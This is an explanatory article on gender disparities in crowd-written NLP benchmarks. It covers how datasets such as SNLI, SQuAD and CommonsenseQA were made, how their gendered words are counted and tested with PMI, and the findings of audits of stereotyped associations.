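# Gender disparities in crowd-written NLP benchmarks

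## How crowd-written benchmarks are made and what a gender disparity in them is

Natural language processing (NLP) is the field that builds computer systems for handling human language. Its researchers compare those systems on benchmarks, which are fixed collections of questions with known answers. Crowd workers wrote many of the best-known benchmarks. Researchers pay these workers per task, usually online, to write or label parts of a dataset. A gender disparity in such a benchmark is an uneven pattern in its gendered words. For example, "he" may appear more often than "she", "she" may appear mainly in kitchen scenes, or the right answer may be "no" more often when the question is about a woman. These patterns matter because researchers often use the same datasets both to train language models and to grade them. Whether the patterns cause harm is a separate question that is harder to answer.

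### Benchmarks, training and testing

*AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (Raji, Bender and colleagues, 2021) defines a benchmark as a dataset and a metric that a research community has adopted for comparing methods. The metric is a rule that reduces a system's results to one number. Together, the dataset and metric stand in for an ability that nobody can measure directly. For example, GSM8K is a set of grade-school mathematics word problems. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) identifies its ability as multi-step mathematical reasoning, its task as giving a short answer to each problem, and its metric as exact match, which counts an answer as correct only if it is identical to the stored one.

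A benchmark is made up of items, each with a context, a question or statement, and a correct answer, called the label. Bean and colleagues point out that these items are in effect a sample from a much larger set that someone might have written, since nobody could write every possible word problem, for example. In a crowd-written benchmark, much of that sample is whatever came to the workers' minds.

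Many datasets are split into parts. A model learns from the examples and labels in the training part. Researchers keep the test part out of training and use it for the final evaluation. Often there is also a development part for checking progress along the way. The definition by Raji and colleagues requires only test data but allows training data too.

Datasets are also reused for purposes their makers didn't have in mind, so a worker's choice of "he" or "she" can stay in circulation for a long time. In instruction tuning, developers pool the training splits of dozens of public datasets, rephrase the items as instructions and train general language models on the mixture. The experiments in *The Inherent Limits of Pretrained LLMs* (2025) used 37 tasks from one such pool. New benchmarks also reuse old data. Of the 445 benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed, 42.6% reused data from existing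 ones.

### What the workers do

Crowd workers do two jobs, writing and labelling. Nangia, Sugawara and colleagues (2021) had them do both in *What Ingredients Make for an Effective Crowdsourcing Protocol*. On Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, a worker received a passage and wrote two questions about it, each with four answer choices. Only one choice could be correct, and the other three had to look plausible to someone who had not read carefully. Other workers then answered the questions, with an extra option for "invalid question". The majority answer, counting the writer's own, became the label, and the researchers threw out questions that got no majority. They aimed to pay at least $15 an hour, and a question in the simplest version of the procedure cost $1.75.

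These datasets are unusual because people write text specifically for them. In *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018) call a dataset "elicited" when people composed its text on request, and "judged" when a program paired up sentences and people only supplied the label. Judged sentences can also carry gender patterns, but those come from the sentences' original sources, whereas elicited text is written by a person who has a blank field to fill in and another task waiting.

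### One protocol: SNLI

The Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus (SNLI) is the standard example. In natural language inference, a system judges whether one sentence, the hypothesis, follows from another, the premise. The label is entailment if the hypothesis follows, neutral if it may or may not be true, and contradiction if it is false when the premise is true.

*A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference* (Bowman, Angeli and colleagues, 2015) describes the procedure. A worker saw the caption of a photo but not the photo. Using only the caption and general knowledge, the worker wrote three new captions: one that was definitely true of the photo, one that might be true and one that was definitely false. The instructions gave examples for a caption about two dogs running through a field. "There are animals outdoors" is definitely true, a caption about puppies running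 to catch a stick might be true, and one about pets sitting on a couch is definitely false because a dog cannot run and sit at the same time.

Poliak (2020), in *A Survey on Recognizing Textual Entailment as an NLP Evaluation*, reprints a set of SNLI items that has a person in it:

| Role | Sentence | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Premise | A woman is talking on the phone while standing next to a dog | |
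| Hypothesis | A woman is on the phone | entailment |
| Hypothesis | A woman is walking her dog | neutral |
| Hypothesis | A woman is sleeping | contradiction |

The premise leaves open whose dog it is. The word "her" in the second hypothesis is the worker's own contribution.

About 2,500 workers produced 570,152 pairs. For each premise, a worker had to write one sentence of each kind, so each label covers about a third of the pairs. Words in a hypothesis can predict its label because the worker chose them with that label in mind, whereas words in a premise hardly can, since the same premise appears once with each label. The instructions let workers decide who appears in the new sentence and what that person is doing.

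Bowman and colleagues then had about a tenth of the pairs checked. Four more workers labelled each of these pairs, and the final label was the one chosen by at least three of the five people, including the writer. About 2% of the checked pairs had no such majority. Some early checkers were guessing at random, so the researchers restricted the job to about 30 people they trusted. The checkers judged whether the label fitted the pair, so a hypothesis that relied on a stereotype would pass as easily as any other if its label was right.

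The finished corpus has 550,152 training pairs, 10,000 development pairs and 10,000 test pairs. The Stanford NLP Group distributes it on the web page *The Stanford Natural Language Inference (SNLI) Corpus*, both as a benchmark and as material for building models. Researchers still use it. For example, *Lost in Inference* (2024) uses the development part in its experiments on large language models. No photo caption appears in more than one part, but all three parts came from the same collection effort, so a habit common among the writers would probably appear in both the training and test data.

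### How English marks gender

Unlike French and German, which give every noun a gender, English marks gender on a few kinds of word: pronouns ("he", "her"), names, nouns such as "woman" or "uncle", and titles such as "Mrs." A gender cue is any word that marks a person as male, female or neither.

In *Toward Gender-Inclusive Coreference Resolution*, Cao and Daumé (2019) distinguish several things that NLP papers had tended to group together as "gendered words". Lexical gender belongs to the word itself, so "mother" is female even when the text isn't about an actual mother. Referential gender exists only where the text refers to somebody. Social gender depends on what people expect. Many people who hear "My cousin is a librarian" will picture a woman, although the sentence contains no gender cue. It makes sense to leave words like "librarian" off an audit's list of cues, because if every librarian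 were counted as female, the audit couldn't be used to find out whether the librarians in a dataset are mostly women.

A crowd worker might write, "Maria has six apples and gives two to her brother." Maria is invented, so the word "her" cannot be right or wrong about a real person's gender, and the cue is a fact only about the text. SNLI's premises are a halfway case because they are captions written by people who had looked at a photo. The word "woman" in a caption records the writer's impression of a real person. The workers who wrote the hypotheses saw only the captions.

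Most audits count only "he", "she" and related words, partly because "they" is harder to interpret. A program can count words from a list, but "they" is usually plural, and the singular "they" often stands for a person whose gender the writer does not know or care about ("if a customer calls, tell them to wait"). A word list alone can't identify the cases where it refers to a particular nonbinary person. Habit seems to be the other reason. Cao and Daumé reviewed about 150 NLP papers that mention gender. Among the 56 that dealt with social gender and with English, 3.5% considered the singular "they" for a specific person, or newer pronouns such as "ze". An audit can therefore report a perfect balance of "he" and "she" without revealing that nonbinary people never appear in the dataset.

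### Three disparities

A writer can vary three parts of this invented item: "She started baking bread at noon and finished at three. Was she done by two?" The pronoun can be "he" or "she", and the job can be baking bread or mending a bicycle. The finishing time can be one o'clock, which makes the label "yes", or three o'clock, which makes it "no". Twelve such items are enough to show each disparity without the other two.

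| Twelve items that show only a | "He" items | …about a bicycle | …with label "yes" | "She" items | …about a bicycle | …with label "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| representation gap | 8 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| gendered association | 6 | 6 | 3 | 6 | 0 | 3 |
| gender-answer correlation | 6 | 3 | 6 | 6 | 3 | 0 |

A representation gap is a difference in how often male and female gender cues occur in a dataset. The first row has two "he" items for every "she" item, but men and women mend bicycles in the same proportion of their items, and half of each group's items are labeled "yes".

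A gendered association is a word or theme that occurs with one gender's cues more often than chance predicts. In the second row, half of the twelve items mention a bicycle and half have "she", so if the two were unrelated, about three items would have both, but none does. Counting pronouns would not reveal this, because there are six of each.

A gender-answer correlation is a statistical link between an item's gender cue and its label. Poliak and colleagues give a formula that works for any word *w* and label *l*:

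$$p(l \mid w) = \frac{\text{count}(w, l)}{\text{count}(w)}$$

This is the share of the items containing the word that have the given label. For "she" and "no" in the third row it is 6/6, or 1, while "no" is the label of only half the items overall. A model that looked at the pronoun and ignored the clock would get all twelve right, which makes the pattern an annotation artifact, a trace of how people wrote the items that lets a model guess labels without doing the task. (With SNLI's three balanced labels, the value to compare against is a third and not a half.)

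In real datasets, these disparities occur together and are rarely all-or-nothing. Small counts are weak evidence of a disparity. If a coin toss decided the gender of each of twelve pronouns, the split would be at least as uneven as eight to four about 39% of the time.

Negative answers and negative contexts are also easy to confuse. A negative answer is a label that denies or rejects something, such as "no", "contradiction", or the marking of a multiple-choice option as wrong. A negative context portrays a person unfavorably, whatever the label. The item "Did she steal the money?" with the label "no" has a negative answer, and that answer clears her. If women repeatedly appear in stories about theft, that is a gendered association, even if the labels are evenly split.

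All three definitions are purely statistical. *Social Bias in Popular Question-Answering Benchmarks* (Kraft, Simon and Schimmler, 2025), by contrast, calls a benchmark socially biased only when its skew follows existing patterns of power and injustice.

### Capability benchmarks and bias tests

The meaning of a gender disparity depends on the dataset's purpose. A capability benchmark measures a skill. Popular examples in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) cover mathematics, science questions, commonsense puzzles and writing code. Such benchmarks aren't designed to measure anything about gender, so a gender disparity in one is normally unintended.

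A bias test uses stereotypes to measure a model's social bias. *BBQ* (Parrish, Chen and colleagues, 2021) contains sets of questions about documented stereotypes along nine social dimensions, including gender. Some contexts leave out the information needed to answer the question, to test whether a model relies on the stereotype instead. Others include that information, to test whether the stereotype overrides the correct answer. Anyone who counted words in BBQ would presumably find gendered associations, because the designers included them deliberately.

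### A dataset, a model and a person

A gender disparity is a property of a dataset, and anyone can establish it by counting, without running a model. Researchers usually test for bias in a model's behavior by changing only the gender in its input. Sharma, Dey and Sinha (2021), in *Evaluating Gender Bias in Natural Language Inference*, pair one premise with two hypotheses that differ only in the words "male" and "female" and check whether the model's answer changes. A gender swap, which is a copy of an existing item with only the gender cues exchanged, allows the same comparison.

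A dataset can be skewed without making a model biased, because the model may never train on it or may train on it without picking up the skew. A model may also be biased for reasons unrelated to that dataset. Sharma and colleagues note that the language models in their study had already learned from huge collections of other text before they were given any inference items, so one cannot tell from a biased answer which body of text the bias came from.

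A system does harm only when it affects a person. Cao and Daumé describe a program that extracts job histories from résumés and misses part of a candidate's experience because he has transitioned and changed his pronouns, so he could miss out on the job. A translation system that gives somebody the wrong pronoun also wrongs that person, even if no decision depends on it. In both cases the system is used on text about real people, and evidence of harm has to come from such uses. A lopsided count of "he" and "she" in a set of invented word problems may be a reason to look for that evidence.

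## How often benchmarks mention women and men

Men outnumber women in many popular question-answering benchmarks, often by a wide margin. The broadest evidence is a 2025 audit by Kraft and colleagues. In several of the benchmarks with large gaps, crowd workers only wrote questions about existing text, so the shortage of women may come from that text. Benchmarks in which workers invented the people are better evidence of the workers' own habits, and the results vary more among these benchmarks.

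### The 2025 audit of question-answering benchmarks

Kraft and colleagues read the papers behind 30 benchmarks and analyzed the data of 20. Two thirds of the 30 were the most cited benchmarks with an active leaderboard on Papers with Code, a catalogue of machine learning datasets that has since closed. The other ten appeared most often in the technical reports of 40 leading or popular language models. Kraft and colleagues chose the benchmarks in September 2024, so newer ones are missing. They count a skew as social bias only if it follows existing patterns of power.

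The researchers identified people and their gender using Wikidata, a public database of notable people, places and things. Some benchmarks already link to Wikipedia articles, and for those the researchers looked up the matching Wikidata entries. For the rest, they ran an entity linker, a program that finds names in a text and matches each one to a database entry. For example, the yes/no benchmark BoolQ includes the question "Did the Queen have any brothers or sisters?" Here "the Queen" links to the entry for Elizabeth II, which lists her gender as female. The researchers used each dataset's test set, or its development set if the test set is secret.

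They then charted the ratio of men to women for every benchmark with more than 30 gender entries. The table gives their results for six sets, along with who wrote the text.

| Benchmark | Origin of the text | Gender entries | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | crowd workers wrote questions about Wikipedia articles | 1,173 | large male majority |
| DROP | crowd workers wrote questions about Wikipedia passages on American football and history | 76 | large male majority |
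| TriviaQA | questions came from quiz websites | 1,820 | large male majority |
| HellaSwag | contexts came from video captions and how-to articles; a program wrote the wrong endings | 309 | among the two closest to balance |
| WinoGrande | crowd workers wrote the sentences | 477 | among the two closest to balance |
| CommonsenseQA | crowd workers wrote the questions | 33 | 28 male, 5 female |

All the benchmarks built on Wikipedia had prominent gaps. People of other genders were absent or nearly absent everywhere.

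Because the linker found so few people in CommonsenseQA, Kraft and colleagues also searched its questions for gendered words. They found 179 questions with "he", "man" or "his" and 49 with "she", "woman", "her" or "hers", a ratio of about 3.7 to 1. One question, "He was working hard on his sculpture, what was he practicing?", would have the same answer if it were about a woman. A source text is unlikely to explain the imbalance, because the workers started from a few everyday concepts and had no passage to follow.

 

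*Toward Deconfounding the Influence of Entity Demographics for Question Answering Accuracy* (Gor, Webster and Boyd-Graber, 2021), an earlier study, is more useful for percentages. It counts the people that questions are about in four datasets: SQuAD, TriviaQA, Natural Questions (Google search queries) and Quizbowl (academic quiz questions). The percentages below are shares of the items that involve a person. They add up to more than 100 because some items involve both a man and a woman.

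| Dataset | Men, training part | Women, training part | Men, development part | Women, development part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 75.7% | 27.5% | 76.3% | 27.6% |
| TriviaQA | 83.8% | 20.5% | 83.3% | 20.3% |
| SQuAD | 87.8% | 13.4% | 95.2% | 5.2% |
| Quizbowl | 91.8% | 10.3% | 91.6% | 9.9% |

Natural Questions has the most women, which Gor and colleagues attribute to its many questions about film, music and sports. The training and development parts are consistent with each other in three of the datasets, but in SQuAD the share of women in the development part is less than half the share in the training part, although Gor and colleagues describe the parts as consistent. Scientists and engineers also appear in 30% of SQuAD's development items about people, compared with 14% of its training items. An audit of SQuAD's development part alone would therefore exaggerate the gender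 gap in the training data.

Crowd workers write mostly about men in some datasets but not in others. In *Queens are Powerful too*, Dinan, Fan and colleagues (2019) counted gendered words in collections of dialogue, including two written by crowd workers. In LIGHT, which is set in a fantasy adventure world, 73.4% of the gendered words were male. In ConvAI2, where workers chat as an invented person with a short personal description, the figure was 50.05%. The setting workers are given seems to matter a great deal.

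Linguists make up sentences to illustrate points of grammar and, like paid crowd workers, they mention men more often than women. For *Gender bias and stereotypes in linguistic example sentences*, Kotek, Dockum and colleagues examined 20 years of these sentences in three leading journals. They counted 12,006 male and 5,670 female arguments, meaning the people or things that a verb relates to one another, such as its subject and object.

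### The occupations of men and women

Kraft and colleagues also compared occupations, which tests for gendered associations as well as a representation gap. They took the occupations from the same Wikidata entries and listed the ten most frequent for each gender. In SQuAD, the women's list includes monarch, consort and homemaker, and the men's includes mathematician, architect and military personnel. In WinoGrande, the women's list includes actor, model, singer, beauty pageant contestant and secretary, and the men's includes racing driver and players of American football, soccer and ice hockey. The May 2025 preprint of the audit reported a similar split for GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, with several athletic jobs in the men's top ten and mostly entertainment jobs in the women's.

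The lists for WinoGrande and GSM8K are weak evidence, though, because the people in these items are mostly invented and often have only a first name. If a linker matches "Jordan" in a word problem to a famous basketball player, the player's occupation goes into the count. Such mismatches were probably common. According to the preprint, the linker found 480 real and 99 fictional people in GSM8K, an unlikely mix for school arithmetic problems. The published version of the audit leaves GSM8K out of its data analysis.

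Kraft and colleagues checked the linker by hand on 50 random items from each benchmark. More than a third of the links it made were wrong (precision 0.63), and it missed about an eighth of the links it should have made (recall 0.87). They acknowledge that errors in the linker and biases in Wikidata may have affected the results, especially for commonsense and scholarly benchmarks.

Linking errors distort a count of genders less than a count of jobs. Gor and colleagues report that their linker confused Elizabeth I with Elizabeth II, which left the gender correct. To find out which jobs WinoGrande gives to women, someone would have to check what the women in its sentences do.

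### What the benchmark papers report about the writers

Published papers don't give enough information to test whether datasets with mostly male writers mention mostly men. Of the 30 papers in the audit, 29 described some human annotation, which covers both writing and labeling. Of those 29, 17 gave no demographic information about the annotators, and none reported their gender. Four papers named a country or region, always in North America. Half of the 30 benchmarks recruited workers through Amazon Mechanical Turk, and half of the papers gave no criteria for choosing workers.

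Kraft and colleagues found only three benchmarks whose documentation clearly addressed social bias in the data. The datasheet for QuAC, a set of conversational questions, warns of a possible bias toward famous men. The paper on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions written by hired experts, notes that the writers tended to use masculine pronouns for scientists. The WinoGrande paper reports a low gender-bias score, but the score is for models trained on the data, not for the data itself. Two thirds of the papers used the words "diverse" or "diversity", but only to describe things like topics and wording, never the people in the items.

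### Where counting goes wrong

The male word list for CommonsenseQA leaves out "him", while the female list includes "her", which corresponds to both "his" and "him". The count therefore includes a question with the phrase "gave her a book" but may miss the same question with "him". Adding "him" could only raise the male total, so the omission makes the reported gap too small, if anything.

Lists of male and female words can be the same length and still not match. *Vision-Language Models Suppress Female Representations Under Ambiguous Input* (2026), a study of models that process images and text, uses 21 words for each gender. The male list includes both "him" and "his", while the female list has only "her" for both and reaches 21 words by including "pregnant". The study repeats its analysis with two other lists, one of which contains only first names.

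Ambiguous words can also inflate a count. *Transcending the "Male Code"* (2023) searched two dialogue datasets, MASSIVE and ReDial, for words that only hint at gender. Removing words that also had a technical meaning or another use in context lowered the share of gendered language from 0.23% to 0.08% in MASSIVE and from 1.2% to 0.19% in ReDial. The remaining gendered language still leaned masculine in both datasets.

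Names can also be hard to classify by gender. *ProText* (2026), a benchmark for detecting misgendering, lists Alex, Charlie and Jordan as gender-neutral. An audit can exclude such names, which shrinks the sample, or guess their gender. Guesses by language models can be unstable. In *Who Gets Counted?* (2026), four ways of asking for the gender of 200 Chinese names produced very different results.

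*BeanCounter* (2024) is a collection of business filings. Among filings with at least one pronoun from the "he", "she" or "they" groups, 94% had a form of "they", compared with 49% for "he" and 30% for "she". Most uses of "they" presumably refer to groups or companies, so a search for the word would reveal little about nonbinary people.

Counts also differ in whom they include. For the invented question "Whom did Marie Curie marry in 1895?", with the answer "Pierre Curie", a search for gendered pronouns and words like "woman" finds nobody, while a count of every named person finds one woman and one man. Gor and colleagues looked for a person in the answer first and checked the question only if they found none. Their method would therefore record a man, although most readers would say the question is about Marie.

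Counting mentions instead of characters can change the size of a gap considerably. In LIGHT, Dinan and colleagues found 1.6 male characters for every female one, but the characters' descriptions mentioned men 2.8 times as often as women. This may be partly because some women are described as somebody's wife or daughter, so their descriptions also mention a man. Most characters had no stated gender, and neither ratio includes them.

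Entity linkers also miss references such as "a man" or "she", because they look for particular people. In CommonsenseQA, the linker found 33 people with a known gender, while the word search found well over a hundred questions with a gender cue. The good result for HellaSwag may have the same weakness, because its video captions often describe an unnamed man or woman. Kraft and colleagues report a word search only for CommonsenseQA.

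Chance could also explain some of the imbalances. If the gender of 31 people, just enough to appear in the audit's chart, were decided by fair coin flips, a split of 21 to 10 or more lopsided would occur about 7% of the time. CommonsenseQA's split of 28 men to 5 women is far too lopsided to be explained by chance, but 33 people are too few to estimate the proportion precisely. Treated as a random sample, they are compatible with a male share of about 69% to 93%.

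When a benchmark contains few gendered words, whether feminine or masculine words are more common can depend on which language version is counted. FLORES is a set of Wikipedia-based sentences for testing machine translation, and *SeamlessM4T* (2023) found extremely few gendered words in it. *The Gender-GAP Pipeline* (2023) counted nearly twice as many feminine words as masculine ones in the English version. Masculine words were slightly more common on average across the languages it covered, even though the sentences are translations of one another.

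### Counts from 2025 and 2026

Recent counts of other benchmarks show smaller gaps, but none of these sets consists of text that crowd workers made up:

| Benchmark | Source | Male | Female | Other or unstated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PersianMedQA | Iranian medical exams | 5,590 | 5,831 | 9,361 |
| NEJM Image Challenge cases | descriptions of real patients | 54.7% | 45.3% | – |
| NAMESAKES | public figures on Wikipedia | 757 | 511 | 1 |

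The exam questions in *PersianMedQA* (2025) are split almost evenly between women and men, perhaps because medicine has patients of both sexes. The second row comes from *Gender Bias in Large Language Models for Healthcare* (2025), which used only 117 cases. If each case were equally likely to be male or female, a gap at least that large would occur about a third of the time, so the gap is not evidence of a preference for male patients. *NAMESAKES* (2026) tests whether image generators have memorized what named people look like. Its makers attribute its skew to Wikipedia. It includes only one nonbinary person, which is too few for any comparison.

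### What to compare the counts with

Measuring a gender gap requires an expected share for each gender, and researchers disagree about what that share should be. Kraft and colleagues think a benchmark's makers should ideally state and defend a target. None of the papers they audited did, and nothing in the benchmarks' purposes seemed to justify a skew, so they assumed an even split. They concede that a dataset with fewer female than male computer scientists may match the real profession, but argue that makers might still choose a more equal target to avoid perpetuating the status quo.

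A second option is the relevant population. For people in general this again means about half women, but for a profession it can mean almost any share. The difficulty is choosing the population. Questions about physicists could reflect today's physicists, those of the last two centuries, or the people who ask questions about physics.

The third option is to compare a benchmark with its source text. *Datasets for Fairness in Language Models* (2025), a survey, puts the female share of pronouns in Wikipedia biographies at 25%. It uses that figure to show how far GAP, a deliberately balanced set of Wikipedia passages, departs from its source. Women appear in 13.4% of SQuAD's training items about people, so SQuAD looks skewed even for Wikipedia. The comparison is rough because one figure counts pronouns and the other counts items. A proper test would count the people in the passages that the workers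 read. If women made up 13% of those people too, the workers did not widen the gap.

The size of the gender gap in DROP depends on the baseline. Many of its passages describe National Football League games, in which the players are men. If the baseline is the source text, questions about those players should mention almost only men, and the workers who wrote them did nothing unusual. A population baseline gives the same result if the population is the league's players, but a very different one if it is the people who might use a question-answering system. Measured against an equal split between women and men, DROP has a large gap, which the workers could hardly have closed because they had to ask about the passages they were given.

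DROP tests counting and arithmetic using football reports, which suit the task because they are full of scores and distances. Reports of women's basketball or athletics are also full of numbers, so DROP could have included them and still tested the same skills.

CommonsenseQA's questions weren't written from source passages and don't focus on a particular profession, so neither can provide a baseline. The natural comparison is therefore an equal split between women and men, and the surplus of men is much harder to explain by anything except the writers' habits and the concepts they were given.

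## Stereotyped contexts and how writing on request produces them

A dataset can mention women and men equally often and still show most of the women in kitchens. Researchers look for such associations by counting which words appear with each gender. In SNLI, they found women linked with gossip and husbands, and men with engineers and workers. Likely causes include the captions that crowdworkers started from, their freedom to invent details, haste, and the habits of a few prolific writers, though the evidence for most of these is indirect. Linguists who make up example sentences for journals produce similar patterns, so low pay and haste can't be the whole explanation.

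### Pointwise mutual information

The usual measure of a gendered association is pointwise mutual information (PMI). It compares how often two words occur together with how often they would if they were independent:

$$\text{PMI}(x, y) = \log_2 \frac{p(x, y)}{p(x)\,p(y)}$$

Take an invented set of 10,000 hypotheses. The word "woman" occurs in 1,000 of them, "kitchen" occurs in 100, and 30 contain both. If the two words were unrelated, a tenth of the "kitchen" hypotheses would also contain "woman", which makes 10. The real number is three times as high, so the PMI is log₂(3), or about 1.58. A PMI of zero means that the words occur together exactly as often as chance predicts, and a negative PMI means that they do so less often. (Many papers use the natural logarithm, which would give 1.10 here.)

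Now suppose that "man" occurs in 2,000 of the hypotheses and that 10 of those contain "kitchen". We would expect 20 by chance, so the PMI is −1. *On the interpretation and significance of bias metrics in texts* (Valentini, Rosati and colleagues, 2021) subtracts one gender's PMI from the other's, which gives 2.58 in this example. Valentini and colleagues show that this difference is the logarithm of how many times as common the word is with one gender as with the other. "Kitchen" occurs in 3% of the "woman" hypotheses and 0.5% of the "man" hypotheses, so it is six times as common with "woman", and log₂(6) is 2.58. Having twice as many "man" hypotheses as "woman" hypotheses doesn't distort the result, because each percentage is a share of that gender's own total. In a 2014 copy of the English Wikipedia, they found that "nurse" was 3.7 times as likely to appear near female words as near male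 ones.

A high PMI doesn't always indicate a stereotype. *Quantifying Gender Bias Towards Politicians in Cross-Lingual Language Models* (2021) gives the example of "pregnant", which should have a high PMI with female words in any realistic text. In an unbiased text, "successful" or "intelligent" would have a PMI near zero for every gender. Someone has to judge which words should be associated with a gender and which should be neutral. The formula also works for more than two genders, as *A Multilingual Perspective on Probing Gender Bias* (2024) points out, if the dataset mentions people of other genders often enough to count.

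PMI is unreliable for rare words. Suppose "zither" occurs in only one of the 10,000 hypotheses, which also contains "woman". The expected number of joint occurrences by chance is 0.1 and the actual number is 1, so the PMI is log₂(10), or 3.32, about twice the value for "kitchen". If the dataset has 1,000 words that occur once each, about 100 of them will appear in a hypothesis with "woman" by chance, and all of them will outrank "kitchen". Crowd-written text has plenty of such words, many of them misspellings.

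The simplest remedy is to set a minimum count, such as ignoring any pair of words that occurs together fewer than five times. A word that occurs only five times has a one in 100,000 chance of appearing next to "woman" every time by luck. But a minimum count also removes real associations that are rare.

A likelihood-ratio test instead sorts the hypotheses into four groups: those with both words, only the first, only the second, or neither. It then compares the probability of the four counts if the words were independent with their probability without that assumption. For "woman" and "kitchen" the test statistic is about 31, and a value above 10.8 would occur by chance less than once in 1,000 times. For "zither" it is 4.6, below even the one-in-100 threshold of 6.6. Researchers who test thousands of pairs need stricter thresholds, because some pairs will pass by chance.

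A margin of error also helps, because a ratio based on small counts is unreliable. With 30 "kitchen" hypotheses for women and 10 for men, the formula derived by Valentini and colleagues gives the sixfold ratio a range of about 3 to 12. If the counts were 3 and 1, the ratio would still be six, but the range would be 0.6 to 58, which includes 1, so the data would be compatible with no association.

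### Stereotypes in SNLI

The main study of gendered associations in a crowd-written benchmark is Rudinger, May and Van Durme's *Social Bias in Elicited Natural Language Inferences* (2017). They expected SNLI to amplify stereotypes because natural language inference asks people what probably follows from a sentence, which may invite the mental shortcuts people use when they stereotype others, and because SNLI's workers had only a one-sentence caption to work from.

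Rudinger and colleagues distinguish caption bias, which was already in the premises, from elicitation bias, which the workers added when they wrote the hypotheses. To measure elicitation bias, they calculated PMI between a word in the premise and a word in the hypothesis. For example, they checked how often "gossip" appears in a hypothesis when "women" appears in its premise.

Words that workers copy from the premise could distort this measure. If a caption mentions a woman in a kitchen and the worker writes "A woman is in a kitchen", the worker hasn't added the kitchen. The code that Rudinger and May released for the study can therefore drop any hypothesis word already in the premise. The paper doesn't mention this filter, but the main example in the code's instructions uses it.

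Rudinger and colleagues ranked the remaining words by PMI, ignored pairs that occurred together fewer than five times, and ran likelihood-ratio tests corrected for the number of pairs. The table shows the top ten words for "women" and "men" under each label, leaving out other words for women and men, such as "ladies" and "guys". Words in the third column were significant at the 0.01 level.

| Label | Word in the premise | Top words that passed the test | Top words that did not |
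|---|---|---|---|
| entailment | women | scarves, smile | affection, dressing, chat |
| entailment | men | cowboys, workers, computers | guitars, remove, dock, boxers |
| neutral | women | actresses, gossip, husbands, nuns, bridesmaids, gossiping | strippers, purses |
| neutral | men | thieves, reminisce, engineers | lumberjacks, supervisors, homosexual, roofers, contractors, groomsmen |
| contradiction | women | bikinis, dresses, men | towels, politics, discussing |
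| contradiction | men | motel | gossip, surfboards, wives, caps, sailors, floors, helmets |

In Rudinger and colleagues' reading of these lists, the workers define women by their looks, their talk and their relation to men, and show men doing physical or technical work. The words associated with children follow the same pattern. "Girls" goes with "ballerinas", "jumprope" and "cheerleaders", and "boys" with "fighting", "recess" and "league".

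The evidence for the singular words is weaker. Across all labels, the top five words for "woman" were "hairdresser", "fairground", "grieving", "receptionist" and "widow", and only "hairdresser" passed the test. None of the top five for "man", which included "rock-climbing" and "armband", passed.

The stereotypes looked strongest under the neutral label. Rudinger and colleagues suspect this is because a neutral hypothesis only has to be possible. Workers writing one can add a job, a motive or a husband that the caption doesn't mention, while those writing something definitely true have to stay close to the caption.

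Some items are openly offensive. One premise describes an adult with red boots and a purse walking down a street, without giving the person's gender. The neutral hypothesis calls this person a prostitute, in cruder language. Another premise mentions a woman in purple shorts, and the hypothesis, which describes the shorts with a sexual insult, is labeled entailment, meaning definitely true. Other items involve race and religion. In one, the premise describes an African American man looking at meat outside a building, and the contradiction describes a Black man in jail. Rudinger and colleagues can only speculate about why workers wrote such things. A reviewer of the paper suggested that some workers saw their job as being "not just contradictory, but outrageously so".

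These results don't cleanly separate what the workers added from what the captions already implied. Suppose a caption reads "A woman is cutting a boy's hair" and a worker writes "A hairdresser is at work". The word "hairdresser" isn't in the caption, so it passes the filter and counts as an association with "woman", but the worker inferred it from the haircut and might have written the same about a man. If Flickr users took more photos of women cutting hair than of men doing so, SNLI could contain this association even if the workers didn't stereotype. Rudinger and colleagues acknowledge that the two sources of bias may not be as independent as their names suggest. A stricter test would give workers the same captions with the genders swapped and compare what they write.

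The likelihood-ratio test also checks only whether a word is independent of "women", not whether it is more common with "women" than with "men". "Gossip" is on the men's list for contradictions too, although it didn't pass the test there. Perhaps some workers who had to write something false about men thought of gossip because it seemed unlike men.

Rudinger and colleagues acknowledge several limits of their study. They printed only some of the lists for lack of space and chose ones that showed harmful stereotypes, so the paper can't establish how typical such lists are. They found fewer stereotypes about race, ethnicity and nationality than about gender, but warn that this may be because gender is easier to see in a photo or because some groups appear too rarely to measure. They also note that their experiences and beliefs influenced what they recognized as a stereotype.

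### Men and women in crowd-written stories

ROCStories is a collection of five-sentence stories about everyday life. *A Corpus and Cloze Evaluation for Deeper Understanding of Commonsense Stories* (Mostafazadeh, Chambers and colleagues, 2016) reports that 932 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk wrote roughly the first 50,000. The collection later grew to 98,161 stories, and *A Simple and Effective Approach to the Story Cloze Test* (2018) confirms that the larger version also came from Mechanical Turk. The workers had no caption or passage to follow, so patterns in ROCStories are better evidence of what people invent than patterns in SNLI.

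Huang, Brahman and colleagues (2021), in *Uncovering Implicit Gender Bias in Narratives through Commonsense Inference*, compared the main characters of these stories with those in stories by GPT-2, an early language model. They treated each story's most frequently mentioned character as the protagonist and used pronouns to identify their gender. In the human-written stories they examined, 4,231 protagonists were male and 3,127 were female, a male share of 57.5%. Most of the remaining stories were in the first person. The gap is much smaller than the one in CommonsenseQA.

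Few stories state outright that a character is clever or beautiful, so Huang and colleagues used COMeT, a model that predicts unstated facts about an event, such as what kind of person would do it and why. They replaced the characters' names and pronouns with placeholders, fed each sentence to the model, and measured how close the predicted traits were in meaning to lists of words about intellect and appearance.

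Male protagonists in the human-written stories scored higher on intellect, and female protagonists scored higher on appearance. The gap in appearance scores was larger in GPT-2's stories. Men and women didn't differ overall in how pleasant or intense their own feelings were, but women were more likely to make other characters feel good. Huang and colleagues also report that women's motives had more to do with family, sex and the body, and men's more with money, power and leisure. The researchers also linked men with risk and death, but only in GPT-2's stories.

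Huang and colleagues acknowledge that COMeT may be biased. The placeholders should prevent "she" or "Tina" from directly affecting its output, and few obvious clues to gender remained in the anonymized sentences: a simple program using only their words guessed the protagonist's gender correctly just 57% of the time. But if COMeT tends to associate cooking with one kind of personality and basketball with another, the measured traits will partly reflect that tendency rather than the stories. The count of protagonists doesn't have this problem, so it is the firmer finding.

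### Source text that already contains stereotypes

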